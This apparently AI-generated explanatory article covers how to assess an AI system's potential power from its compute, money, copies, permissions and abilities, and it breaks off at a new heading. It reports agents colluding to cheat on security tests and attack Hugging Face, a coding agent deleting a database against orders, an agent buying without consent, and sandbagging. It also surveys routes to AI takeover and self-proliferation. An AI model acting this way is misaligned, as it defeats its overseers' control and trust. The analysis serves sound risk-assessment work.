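# Assessing an AI system's potential power by its resources and abilities

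## What resources, abilities and power mean here

Assessing an AI system's potential power means estimating what it could bring about in the world. The estimate starts from the system's resources, which are what it has, such as computing hardware, money, running copies, machines and permissions, and its abilities, which are what it can do, such as plan, write software, persuade people or carry out research. Theorists of catastrophic risk make such estimates, and AI developers, government institutes and forecasters do so in part. Assessing only how intelligent a system is would leave out much of what determines its effects.

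A language model is a program that has learnt from large amounts of text how to produce more of it. A person might type a question to one in a chat window, read the answer and leave. A company might run the same model as several thousand agents at once, give them email, bank accounts and an internet connection, and let them pursue a goal for weeks. The model's internal numbers are the same in both cases, and it would get the same marks in an examination. The two cases differ in how many copies are running, what they own, what they can reach, and what people allow them to do without asking.

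Groups of agents on nearly this scale exist. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that, according to an independent investigation, around 1,200 OpenAI agents worked together to cheat on cybersecurity tests, and that an attack on the company Hugging Face became part of that effort. The investigators, a three-person team from the research nonprofit METR, had far too many records to read by hand, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had cooperated in the attack. A list of the model's skills would be the same whether it was helping with the attack or with the investigation.

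### The parts of an AI system

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses *model* to mean a computer program that turns inputs into predictions, classifications or new material such as text. Most current models learn from data, and what they learn is stored in their *weights*, numbers that are adjusted repeatedly during training. A *system* is one or more models together with whatever makes them usable, such as a chat interface or an output filter. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues) also counts as part of the system the standing instructions that a developer places before every user's message and the databases in which the model can look things up, because changing either can change what the system can do without changing the weights.

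An *agent* is an AI that plans towards a goal, works through many uncertain steps and acts on its environment with little or no human oversight. Examples of such actions in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) include creating files, doing things on the web and handing tasks to other agents. Extra software called scaffolding turns a model into an agent by passing the model's output to tools and feeding the results back to the model.

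An *instance* is one running copy of a model. Once developers have trained a model, they can run as many instances as their hardware can support, whereas each new human expert has to be educated separately. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes this comparison but adds that copies need memory, energy and maintenance, may all make the same mistake, and may coordinate badly.

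Language models read and write in *tokens*, fragments of text that are often a short word or part of a longer one. *Compute* is the computation used to train or run a model. It is usually measured in *FLOP*, where one FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers at some precision. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) gives about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the training of GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023. For running a model, the relevant measure is FLOP per second. The same work puts human thought at around 7 tokens per second and estimates that a large model needs roughly 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second to match that pace, or as little as 3 × 10¹⁴ after later gains in efficiency. By a rough calculation, the compute used to train GPT-4 could run about 200 copies of such a model at that pace for a year at the higher rate, or about 2,000 at the lower one.

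### Resources, affordances and abilities

A *resource* is something a system has or can use, and can gain or lose. The main examples are compute, money, copies of itself, machines and permissions. Unlike the others, permissions exist only as long as people honour them. They make up a system's *delegated authority*, the decisions and actions that people let it take on their behalf.

An *affordance* is a tool, connection or opportunity for action that a system's environment offers it. Sharkey and colleagues' standard example is internet access. They count resources in the environment as affordances, but it is useful to distinguish the two. For example, a bank balance is a resource, but the system can't spend it without an affordance such as a payment service.

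An *actuator* is anything through which a system acts physically, such as a robot, a laboratory device, a vehicle, or a person who carries out its instructions for pay. People count because a system with no body can still move a parcel by getting someone to carry it.

How much depends on affordances is plainest where there are none. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) takes the case of a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be very intelligent and yet has no way of acting on the world. (Many actual patients can still move their eyes and, with help, spell out messages, so even they have one narrow affordance, and it matters a great deal to them.)

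An *ability* is something a system can do with given resources. Most of the literature uses the word "capability", which the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines as the range of tasks a system can perform and how competently it performs them. Our definition includes "with given resources" because claims about ability are ambiguous. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024) distinguishes the general claim that Jian can hit a home run from the claim that Jian can hit one on the next pitch. If Jian is a good batter but has left the bat at home, only the general claim is true.

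Sharkey and colleagues turn this ambiguity into a scheme with three levels:

- *Absolute capabilities* are everything the system could do under any hypothetical set of affordances. A chat model in cold storage, loaded on no machine, keeps all of these.
- *Contextual capabilities* are what it could do now, with the affordances it has. A model that knows how to browse the web but has no connection cannot browse.
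- *Reachable capabilities* add whatever it could do with affordances that it could obtain from where it stands. Their example is a model that cannot add two six-digit numbers but can browse the web, and so can find a calculator there.

In these terms, the chat model and the thousands of agents have nearly the same absolute capabilities but very different contextual ones. The reachable level matters most for estimating power and is the hardest to measure, because it depends on the system's skill at obtaining more resources. Sharkey and colleagues imagine a highly capable system that can only exchange messages with researchers through a terminal. If it could persuade them to grant it internet access, it could do far more than its present connections allow. An assessor who multiplied a score for ability by a score for access would miss this, because a system can use its ability to gain access.

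Other writers draw the boundary differently. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing agents, treats a system's components and design as affordances, and executing code or altering an agent's permissions as capabilities. Under the definitions above, altering permissions requires both a skill and a surrounding system in which the permissions can be changed. Published lists of resources and abilities differ for reasons like this, so an assessor who borrows from several can easily count one item twice.

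### Power

Much of this literature shares a working definition from a footnote in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), which uses "power" for roughly whatever, in a given environment, "helps a wide variety of agents pursue a wide variety of objectives". *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales 2024) adopts the definition and gives money as the plain example, along with control of broadly useful technologies such as computing and energy generation. Cash counts as power because it helps with nearly any objective, while a concert ticket, which helps with only one, hardly counts. The definition is also practical because an assessor can apply it without knowing the system's objectives.

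Bales points out that this account describes only *power-to*, the capacity to achieve things, whereas philosophers also speak of *power-over*, the capacity to get others to do what they otherwise would not. One party can gain power-to without any loss to others. For example, a researcher who cures cancer grows rich, and the patients benefit too. Power-over is always held over someone, but it need not be sinister. A basketball coach has it over a team that has agreed to be coached. Bales concludes that one cannot argue directly from "AI systems will be able to achieve a great deal" to "humans will be disempowered", because the first claim is about power-to and the second is about power-over.

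An assessment needs both senses. People would resist many of the outcomes that cause concern, and whether a system could bring them about depends on who resists and with what. Power therefore means the capacity to bring about outcomes in the world, including against opposition, and it is relative to what others can do. For example, skill at finding flaws in software gives a system less power once every defender has a tool with the same skill. Carlsmith lists tasks such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion and military or political strategy, and he similarly acknowledges that which of them yield power, and how much, can shift dramatically as society and technology change. How much power should count as dangerous is a separate question, on which theorists differ.

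### Why a test score is not a measure of power

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. An assessor has to make two inferences to get from a benchmark score to a statement about power, and either can be wrong.

The assessor infers an ability from the score. The *International AI Safety Report* cautions that success depends heavily on the particular examples in the test, and that AI systems' profiles of strengths differ from those of people. A person who answers expert science questions can normally count the objects in a photograph, but Bengio and colleagues report that leading AI systems can excel at expert questions and still struggle to count objects or to recover from basic errors in long pieces of work. Scores can also understate ability, because better instructions or scaffolding, or more computing time per answer, may draw out skills that the test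 missed. As Sharkey and colleagues observe, a test of behaviour can show that a system has an ability but cannot conclusively show that it lacks one.

The assessor infers an effect on the world from the ability. GPT-4 could pass a bar examination, but passing gave it no licence, clients or standing in court. Those are resources and authority that people grant or withhold. More generally, Sienicki and Sienicki argue that identical models can carry different risks, because one sits in an isolated test environment while another talks to users, operates tools or feeds into important decisions. They also describe the opposite error, which is to overlook that several moderate abilities, none of them striking on a benchmark, may support effective action when somebody combines them in a suitable workflow.

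Test scores are useful evidence of an AI system's abilities, but assessing its resources requires other evidence, such as hardware counts, account balances, access logs and contracts.

### Why power is a separate question from motive

A system's resources, abilities and power are distinct from its *propensity*, which is Sharkey and colleagues' term for its tendency to behave in one way rather than another. GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model, was able to produce harmful content, as users showed by getting round its safeguards, but it had little propensity to do so and usually declined.

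Carlsmith's argument separates a system's abilities from its motives. He asks whether systems will outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, whether they will plan, and whether they will understand what gaining power would do for them. He then asks whether they would seek power in ways that nobody intended. Bales thinks AI systems are unlikely to seek power insatiably, but still considers it worth asking what would happen if they acquired a great deal of it. A system's power can also do harm when the system has little autonomy and no goals of its own, because a harmful user can supply the motive and often the actuators.

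The two questions also call for different evidence. A tester can show that a system has a dangerous ability by finding one setting in which the ability appears, but showing how the system tends to behave takes a representative sample of all the settings it might meet. Sharkey and colleagues consider such a sample much harder to get.

In practice, a system's power cannot be assessed entirely separately from its motives. Bengio and colleagues define *sandbagging* as performing below one's real level on an evaluation, potentially to avoid scrutiny or restrictions, and report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often. When a model sandbags, its propensities distort the measurement of its abilities. Motives also affect how long an estimate stays valid. Carlsmith notes that the harm from a system that does not seek power is more easily limited by the power it already has. A system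 that does seek power may acquire more, so an initial inventory of its resources and abilities is only a starting point.

### Who makes these assessments, and for what decisions

Developers make these assessments to decide which safeguards a model needs before release. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that in 2025 published or updated safety frameworks, which set out how a company plans to manage risks as its models become more capable. Several companies added safeguards to new models that year because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to develop biological weapons. That judgement was about what a person and a model could do together, with the person doing the physical work and providing the laboratory.

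Government institutes also test models and may come to act as an alarm system. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* propose that these institutes alert one another when a model gains an ability that tends to precede a more dangerous one, and that the same findings trigger companies' safety commitments.

Forecasters ask what AI systems will be able to do by a future date. Bengio and colleagues drew on work by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the Forecasting Research Institute for scenarios that policymakers can use while evidence is incomplete.

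Theorists of catastrophic risk look furthest ahead and give the least precise answers. In 2021 Carlsmith estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5 per cent, and a year later raised the estimate to more than 10 per cent. The estimate came from a six-premise argument in which the power of the systems was one part. Sienicki and Sienicki use a similar breakdown, into capability, autonomy, access, persistence and strategic competence, but they decline to give a probability because, they say, nobody has a calibrated scale for the parts.

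A full assessment takes these steps in order:

1. Define the system, what it starts with, and the outcome in question.
2. Choose a list of resources and abilities.
3. Measure or estimate each item on the list.
4. Combine the items, looking for the one whose shortage limits the rest.
5. Allow for the people, institutions and other systems that would oppose the outcome.
6. Turn the result into a forecast.
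7. Check the forecast against events.

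## Defining the system, its starting position and the outcome in question

Before judging whether an AI system could do serious damage, an assessor must define the system, what it has at the start, and what counts as serious damage. Two assessors who define these differently can agree on every measurement and still reach opposite answers. A dispute over whether AI could cause human extinction, described below, stems largely from such differences.

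### Choosing the unit

The narrowest unit is the model by itself. It is the easiest to test, but it rarely acts alone. Sharkey and colleagues describe a model that has no skill at attacking computers. If its developer adds documentation for attack software to the standing instructions, the system may learn the skill from that text while it runs. They conclude that a change to the standing instructions may call for a new audit even if the weights stay the same. In a related objection to laws that regulate single models, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that powerful systems now combine several models with other software and hardware. Testing each model separately would not show what the combined system can do.

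An assessment can also treat all copies of a system as one unit. If one instance may send 100 emails a day, a thousand instances may send 100,000, so a limit that looked strict for one copy is loose for the whole group. The roughly 1,200 agents in the Hugging Face case worked together, so assessing any one of them would have missed whatever they could do only as a group. Copies belong in one unit when they pursue a common goal or can pass work to each other. Thousands of instances answering unrelated customers are closer to separate systems.

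The widest unit includes the people who use the system. In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, Sotala imagines an AI that officially only advises a corporation. Its advice has never been wrong, and no employee wants to risk their job by going against it. Together with the people who follow its advice, the model has the corporation's money, staff and contracts, although it produces only text itself. The drawback is that this unit credits the system with things people could withdraw if they stopped cooperating. An assessor who uses it should therefore note what the people contribute and how easily they could stop.

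What to include in the system being assessed depends on the decision at hand. A developer about to publish a model's weights has to consider the model with any tools that anybody might add. A company about to give its agent a payment card needs to assess the agent together with its tools and the staff who check its work.

### Recording the starting position

Sharkey and colleagues distinguish between absolute, contextual and reachable capabilities, and this distinction shows why the starting position needs its own entry. A new connection expands what a system can do now (its contextual capabilities) and what it could come to do (its reachable capabilities), but does not change its absolute capabilities. Training on a fixed body of text may greatly increase a model's absolute capabilities, even though the model can only predict more of the text during that training. Because a system can change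 in either of these ways, the description of its starting position needs a date.

According to Sharkey and colleagues, a system's affordances depend on:

- how many people it deals with and how deeply other systems incorporate it;
- its actuators, interfaces and scaffolding;
- whether it trains on stored data or through a live connection to the world;
- the guardrails around it.

Releasing a model to the public suddenly changes the first of these, and theft of its weights can do the same. The same paper recommends releasing a system in stages, to trusted testers before the general public, with an audit before each stage.

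*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), also from Apollo Research, offers a scheme that an organisation can fill in before deploying a system. The scheme covers the system's deployment context, affordances and permissions. It leaves out abilities and propensities because researchers have not agreed on which ones a system would need to escape human control, at what level, or in what combination.

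An AI system's *deployment context* is the environment it works in and what it is used for. An AI that transliterates old documents for an army and one that helps select targets both work in a military environment, but only the second is in what Stix and colleagues call a high-stakes context. In such a context, a malfunction would do severe harm, and complexity and time pressure would help the harm spread. They suggest that critical infrastructure, military uses and AI research count as high-stakes contexts.

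*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* advises considering every action that each *affordance* makes possible, including those nobody has in mind. A tool's name can be a poor guide to these actions. The paper gives the example of a connector to GitHub, a site where programmers store and revise code, which lets an agent both read proposed changes and make its own. Similarly, an agent that can create cloud computing accounts and manage their credentials can allocate computing resources to itself or widen its own privileges.

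*Permissions* are the actions that people authorise the system to take through its affordances. For example, an agent may be able to read posts on a social media site without having permission to publish any. An agent that has permission to publish can't use it until it has a connection to the site.

In an estimate of power, a permission counts as a limit only if something other than the system enforces it, such as a missing password, a bank's cap on payments or a person who has to sign. Stix and colleagues mention a coding system that wiped a company's entire production database after explicit instructions to change nothing. They also mention Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses websites, which made a purchase when the user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. OpenAI had trained Operator to ask for consent before buying anything. Both systems had the affordance but not the permission,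 and acted anyway.

The starting position also has to allow for what the system could gain. Stix and colleagues warn that advanced systems may manipulate poorly informed users into granting them more affordances and permissions. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) gives a formal way to sort the possibilities. Let *A* be the set of capabilities that a system holds and *F* a set of forbidden ones. Every goal outside *F* then belongs to exactly one of these classes:

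- *Already reachable*: the system can get there with the capabilities in *A*, used together.
- *Safely acquirable*: it can get there by obtaining further capabilities, without passing through *F*.
- *Structurally unsafe*: every path to the goal passes through *F*.

Suppose an agent can read invoices and write in the ledger, so it can already match one against the other. With access to a calendar it could also schedule payments, so scheduling is safely acquirable. If closing the accounts requires an administrator's password, and the agent is forbidden to hold that password, then closing the accounts is structurally unsafe even though the goal is harmless. The paper proves that every safe path of acquisition starts in a "near-miss frontier", the set of capabilities one safe step away. An assessor can therefore start with what a system might obtain next, without tracing every possible future.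 However, the proof assumes a known map of capabilities and how they combine, which nobody has for a real general-purpose system.

### Fixing the outcome

People who worry about "loss of control" often have very different events in mind. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes it as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The *International AI Safety Report* describes it as systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. On a literal reading, the wiped database fits the EU's definition but not the report's, although Stix and colleagues doubt that the EU meant to include anything so minor.

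To find out what writers on the subject do mean, they reviewed 130 works. They found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, of which only 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of economic cost. They sorted outcomes by severity, meaning how many people suffer and how badly, and by persistence, meaning how hard the harm is to interrupt:

- *Deviation* is harm that people can contain fairly easily, costing less than about $1.4 billion. The figure comes from a threshold that the US government set for a national-level event, adjusted for inflation.
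- *Bounded loss of control* is great damage that people can contain, though perhaps at great cost.
- *Strict loss of control* is total and permanent, as human extinction would be.

Eight of the 12 scenarios were bounded, four were strict and none was a mere deviation. The costs ran from $30 billion to $550 trillion, and many were Stix and colleagues' own rough calculations. They used the same cost to measure both severity and persistence, so their graph cannot show an event that is very harmful but quick to stop. It is better to state severity and persistence separately, as an amount of harm and a period within which it would have to happen.

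### Decisive and major strategic advantage

The best-known upper threshold is a *decisive strategic advantage*, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in *Superintelligence* (2014) as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* finds this too broad to test and proposes a narrower version. An actor has the advantage if it can, acting alone, stop all others from developing technology stronger than its own while it continues to develop, and might plausibly choose to do so. An assessor can then ask which rivals the actor would have to stop, what materials it would need, and how long it would have to hold on to the AI.

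It is debatable whether an actor must be willing to use an option for it to give a decisive advantage. In the early Cold War, the United States had atomic weapons and the means to deliver them, and the Soviet Union did not. Some senior American officers argued for a preventive war, but President Eisenhower was appalled by the expected number of deaths. Pimpale concludes that an option an actor would never use gives it no decisive advantage, so the same weapon might be decisive for a terrorist group but not for a democracy. This is reasonable for predicting what states will do, but for estimating power it seems better to record capacity and willingness separately, because a change of leadership can alter willingness while the weapons stay the same.

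Sotala proposes a lower threshold called a *major strategic advantage*, which is a level of advantages great enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. A catastrophe here means serious damage to human well-being on a global scale, with ten million or more deaths.

Lowering the threshold from world domination to catastrophe changes which abilities matter. To dominate the world, a system would have to overcome every serious opponent and then stay in control, so one badly missing ability could be enough to defeat it. As a rough rule, an assessor concerned with domination should therefore look for the system's weakest necessary ability. To cause a catastrophe, the system may need only one of what Sotala calls *crucial capabilities*, such as social manipulation, cyberwarfare or biological warfare, at a level that existing defences cannot handle. It could be mediocre at everything else,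 so the assessor should generally look for its strongest dangerous ability.

An AI can also reach the lower threshold through delegated authority instead of skill. Sotala points out that a person of ordinary intelligence could start a world war if authorised to control a nuclear power's arsenal, and an AI with the same authority would not need an exceptional score on any test to do so.

Rivalry affects the thresholds for domination and catastrophe differently. Pimpale argues that if AI improves over months or years, several projects will probably advance together and none will gain the lead that domination requires. Sotala argues that competing AI systems in such a world would each have a reason to act early, even with a slim chance of success, because waiting may give a rival the advantage. A failed attempt could still kill millions of people, which is one reason Sotala expects several routes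 to catastrophe.

### Working backwards from extinction

In 2025 RAND, an American research organisation, published a study of whether an AI could cause human extinction, defined as the death of every human being. The team started from that outcome and worked backwards, leaving aside whether an AI would try to cause it. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. Working with an engineer and a mathematician, he tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat.

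RAND researchers took three familiar threats and worked out what each would need to kill everyone. The table combines Vermeer's account with the report passages that appear in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*.

| Scenario | Main obstacle to extinction | RAND's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | People are too numerous and dispersed for the world's 12,000 or so warheads, even allowing for fallout and nuclear winter | No plausible way for AI to cause extinction |
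| Pandemic | Some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to reach them afterwards | Not shown to be a likely extinction risk, but not ruled out |
| Deliberate heating of the climate | Somebody would have to make greenhouse gases far more potent than carbon dioxide on an industrial scale without detection | A true extinction threat, though AI's part in it is unclear |

Much of the difficulty comes from how strict the outcome is. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer says a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. An AI would therefore have to keep working after the collapse of the society that supplies its electricity and repairs its computers.

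The team derived four requirements from the three scenarios. The AI would need the objective of causing extinction, control over key physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people while avoiding detection, and the means to keep operating without human maintainers. If any one were missing, the attempt would fail. The objective is a motive, and control of physical systems depends largely on affordances. Operating without maintainers would take robots, power and spare parts as well as skill. Only persuasion and deception resemble what tests of language models usually measure, so a list based on existing benchmarks would have missed most of what RAND found necessary.

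RAND concluded that extinction was not plausible in these scenarios unless an actor intended it, and that even then the actor would face significant constraints. Vermeer adds that somebody could plausibly create an AI that met all four requirements, perhaps unintentionally. Some of the requirements may also become easier to meet. Later in 2025, in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues examined the converging trends in robotics and advanced AI.

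The Existential Risk Observatory objected in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that an advanced AI would not be limited to the three threats RAND chose. The objection is fair, because working backwards can test only the routes that somebody has thought of.

The group's larger objection concerns the outcome. It argues that an AI would only need to take control, after which it could cause extinction by any means and at any speed. Its example is the Netherlands, a country of 9 million that surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, or roughly one for every 8,000 inhabitants of the country. The ratio understates what the conquest took, because a German army had already invaded. Even so, taking control is clearly easier than killing everyone. An AI that ruled over living people would not have to hunt down isolated communities. It could also leave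 the power stations to their human staff, so at least in the first stage it would not need to survive without human maintainers.

A reader replied under the post that this unfairly changes the question, since RAND deliberately studied only ways of causing extinction. RAND's finding about direct extinction is compatible with the group's claim about control, because they concern different outcomes. Using the study as evidence that AI could not take over would be a mistake.

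### A scope statement for an office agent

A scope statement records the unit, starting position and outcome on one page before any measurement begins. The example below is for a fictional agent that pays the bills of a wholesale company with offices in Leeds, Bristol and Cardiff.

| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| Unit | The Leeds instance, with its model, standing instructions and tools. The Bristol and Cardiff instances and the staff are outside the unit. |
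| Period | One working week, Monday to Friday |
| Deployment context | Checking and paying suppliers' invoices in an ordinary business |
| Resources | Use of a company account holding £400,000 |
| Affordances | Reads invoices and staff records, sends email, and submits payments to the bank. It has no web access. |
| Permissions | Up to 30 payments a day of up to £200 each. The finance manager must approve anything larger. |
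| Enforcement | The bank's software applies both limits |
| Oversight | A clerk checks all payments on Friday evening and can switch the agent off |
| Level assessed | Contextual: what the agent can do with its present affordances and permissions |
| Outcome | More than £50,000 goes to the wrong recipients within the week |

The agent could misdirect at most 30 × £200 × 5, or £30,000. The outcome is therefore out of reach, and the assessor can conclude this without testing any of the agent's skills. The next table changes one line at a time and keeps the others the same.

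| Line changed | New entry | Most the agent could misdirect | Outcome possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | All three instances, each with its own limits | £90,000 | Yes |
| Permissions | Up to £500 per payment | £75,000 | Yes |
| Enforcement | The standing instructions alone | £400,000 | Yes |
| Oversight | The clerk checks every evening and stops the agent at the first wrong payment | £6,000 | No |
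| Level assessed | Reachable | £400,000 | Only if the manager approves larger payments |
| Outcome | More than £25,000 | £30,000 | Yes |

These are upper limits, and a real agent might fall well short of them. Changing the level assessed also changes what the assessor has to measure. The agent can email the finance manager to ask for approval, so the answer now depends on how well it can persuade or deceive her and how carefully she reads what she signs.

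The assessment would change further if the outcome in question were the disclosure of the company's staff records. The limits on payments would then be irrelevant. The agent can already read the records and send email, so it could disclose them in a single message on Monday morning, more than four days before the clerk's check.

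## Choosing a list of resources and abilities

The scope statement for the office agent mentioned a bank account, an email connection and a payment limit because those determined whether the agent could misdirect £50,000. With a more capable system and a larger outcome, an assessor cannot tell beforehand which items will determine the answer, and a standard list makes her less likely to overlook one. Several lists exist, but their compilers had different purposes, so most cover either resources or abilities thoroughly and the other in less detail.

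### Advantages of being digital

Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, surveyed what might allow a mind that runs on a computer to outdo people. Such a mind could be an AI or an *upload*, a hypothetical human mind moved into software. He was interested in *optimization power*, an agent's general ability to achieve its goals, which depends on its allies and resources as well as its intelligence. His four categories are:

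- *Hardware*: greater serial processing power lets a mind think faster, and greater parallel power and memory let it consider more at once.
- *Self-improvement*: a mind with access to its own code could improve its algorithms, design new mental modules for particular kinds of problem, and edit its motivation so that it never gets bored or tired.
- *Co-operation*: digital minds have copyability, which means that anyone with the hardware can duplicate them with their skills intact. Copies could also share one set of goals, communicate faster and more clearly than people, and pass single skills to one another.
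- *Human handicaps*: people rely on faulty rules of thumb, imagine other minds as human, and tend to believe what is socially useful.

The last category mostly describes the people an AI might face, so it belongs in the assessment of opposition, not in an inventory of the system.

Bostrom's ten advantages of digital intelligence cover much the same ground. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces the passage from *Superintelligence*. Five advantages come from hardware: the speed of the computing elements, the speed of communication between them, their number, storage capacity, and a single item that combines reliability, lifespan and sensors. The other five come from software: editability, duplicability, coordination of goals among copies, memory sharing, and new modules, senses and algorithms. Some of the gaps are enormous. For example, a neuron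 fires at most about 200 times a second, whereas a modern microprocessor runs at about 2 billion cycles a second. Bostrom meant the list to give readers a rough idea of what digital minds might be like, not to measure any particular one.

Both lists compare computers with brains, so they are not much help in telling one AI system from another. A chess program has most of Bostrom's ten advantages, since it runs on fast, reliable hardware and anybody can copy or edit it, but it has very little power. To use such a list, an assessor has to turn each advantage into a quantity, replacing "can be copied" with "has hardware for 500 copies". Neither list includes money, machines or permissions, although Sotala discusses how a digital mind might earn money or act through a front company.

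Sotala also worked out which advantages depend on a common cause. More hardware would increase processing power and also strengthen copyability, communication and the design of new modules. Co-operation, communication, skill transfer and freedom from bias all depend to some degree on how easily somebody can understand and modify a digital mind. His dozen advantages are therefore not independent reasons to expect AI systems to be powerful. If digital minds were hard to modify, most of the advantages would weaken together.

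### Ways of gaining power

Bostrom's other list consists of skills. He calls them *cognitive superpowers* and chose them for their value to an AI that wants to take control of the world. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 8* summarises the use he gives each one:

| Superpower | Use |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Raising its own intelligence |
| Strategising | Achieving distant goals and overcoming opposition |
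| Social manipulation | Escaping human control, winning support, and steering what people do |
| Hacking | Stealing hardware, money and infrastructure, and escaping human control |
| Technology research | Creating military force, surveillance or space transport |
| Economic productivity | Making money to spend on the takeover |

A skill counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. An AI that could beat any individual hacker, but not the world's security industry, would lack the hacking superpower. An assessor therefore cannot fill in this list by examining the AI alone. An AI can also use some skills on the list to gain others. For example, one with strong skills in AI research might use them to build the social skills it lacks.

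Hardware and money appear in this scheme only as things that a system obtains through the skills. That suits a system that starts with only its intelligence better than one that a company has already supplied with accounts and tools. Readers of *Superintelligence 8* met this problem when discussing an AI that only traded shares and came to own a large part of the world's assets. One replied that governments and exchanges would close the stock markets before they tolerated such dominance. Another was more worried by an AI that ran a shipping conglomerate, because it would already know how to act on the physical world. Both AIs would rate highly for economic productivity, but they differ in their means of acting on the physical world and in how easily other people could make their holdings worthless.

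Carlsmith drew on the superpowers for a longer list of mechanisms by which an AI might gain power, and he included resources. He notes what many of the eleven mechanisms require or what limits them:

- *Capability enhancement* may take compute, data and slow trial and error.
- *Secrecy* is difficult where governments, banks and computing centres monitor activity, and a factory or laboratory is hard to hide.
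- *Hacking* has to succeed against the defences of its own time.
- *Compute* may be widespread but in high demand, and a chip factory costs billions of dollars.
- *Financial resources* depend on the system's starting position, its abilities and its competitors.
- *Automated infrastructure*, such as factories, vehicles and power grids, is easier for an AI to control than infrastructure that needs human workers.
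- *Human labour* is available through payment, promises, persuasion or coercion.
- *Social influence* covers political debate, legal processes and the direction of research.
- *Technology development* can require laboratories, workers, experiments and time.
- *Coordination* may be much easier among copies of one system than among people.
- *Destructive capacity* includes weapons and threats to the conditions that people need to survive, though Carlsmith adds that an AI's main route to power could be peaceful.

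He wanted to make the discussion concrete and to show that a system that seeks power may still fail to get it.

Under the definitions used here, compute, money, infrastructure and labour are resources, while hacking and technology development are abilities. Social influence and destructive capacity are closer to results of having these. An assessor who has recorded a system's persuasive skill, budget and access to a large audience has already recorded most of what would give it social influence. Carlsmith leaves planning off his list because he already assumes that the systems plan. He also leaves off delegated authority, which matters a great deal for systems that people have put in charge of something.

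### Lists for testing models

In 2023, researchers from several AI companies and institutes proposed that developers test their models for abilities that could contribute to extreme harm, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, listed nine:

- *cyber-offence*;
- *deception*;
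- *persuasion and manipulation*;
- *political strategy*;
- *weapons acquisition*, which includes helping to build new weapons;
- *long-horizon planning*;
- *AI development*;
- *situational awareness*, a model's knowledge of what it is and of whether it is in training, in a test or in real use;
- *self-proliferation*, which involves breaking out of its environment and setting up more AI systems elsewhere.

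Shevlane and colleagues deliberately left generally useful skills, such as browsing the internet and understanding text, off their list of nine abilities. That is sensible for a list of warning signs, since nearly every model has those skills. An estimate of power should include them, however, because a system that is excellent at hacking may still fail at something ordinary. Shevlane and colleagues also point out that a user, hired workers or another AI can supply an ability that the model lacks. A model with a low rating on one of the nine may therefore be less limited when it has such help than when it works alone.

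Self-proliferation differs from the other items on the list because it is a sequence of steps that uses several abilities and resources. Its description includes exploiting a software flaw or winning over an engineer, evading monitoring, earning revenue, renting computers and running many other AI systems. A model that improved only at hacking would therefore probably rate higher on two items, hacking and self-proliferation.

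Other lists of dangerous capabilities include motives. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), for example, discusses deception, situational awareness, power seeking, autonomous replication and agency as dangerous capabilities. Power seeking is a propensity, so it does not belong in a list of what a system can do.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* separates research on the capabilities that would let a system undermine human control from research on how often and why systems use them. Its contributors, citing the *International AI Safety Report*, judged in 2026 that AI capabilities were not yet sufficient for a loss of control. They add that people could also lose control by deliberately releasing highly agentic systems, or by letting AI systems gradually gain economic, cultural and governmental influence. Testing for the nine abilities would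 not detect either development, because both depend on what people hand over.

Developers' own lists are shorter. Bengio and colleagues tabulate the risks that twelve companies' safety frameworks covered at the start of 2026. Eleven cover biological or chemical weapons, eleven cover cyberattacks or malware, six cover automated AI research or self-improvement, and three cover manipulation. The table's entry for Anthropic describes version 2.2 of its policy, which version 3.0 replaced in February 2026, according to the company's policy page. OpenAI's framework, which is typical, covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level in a category if it could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and the "Critical" level if it could introduce unprecedented ones. At Critical, OpenAI commits to halting further development until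 its safeguards and security meet a matching standard. Google DeepMind adds harmful manipulation and misalignment to a similar set.

Companies use these lists to trigger safeguards, so they choose abilities that call for particular safeguards. None of the twelve lists has a separate entry for political strategy, earning money, or hardware. A developer usually knows how much hardware its model runs on and which tools it has connected, so it can leave these off its list. An outsider who used the same list would miss the system's resources, which are half of the assessment.

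### A purely cognitive list

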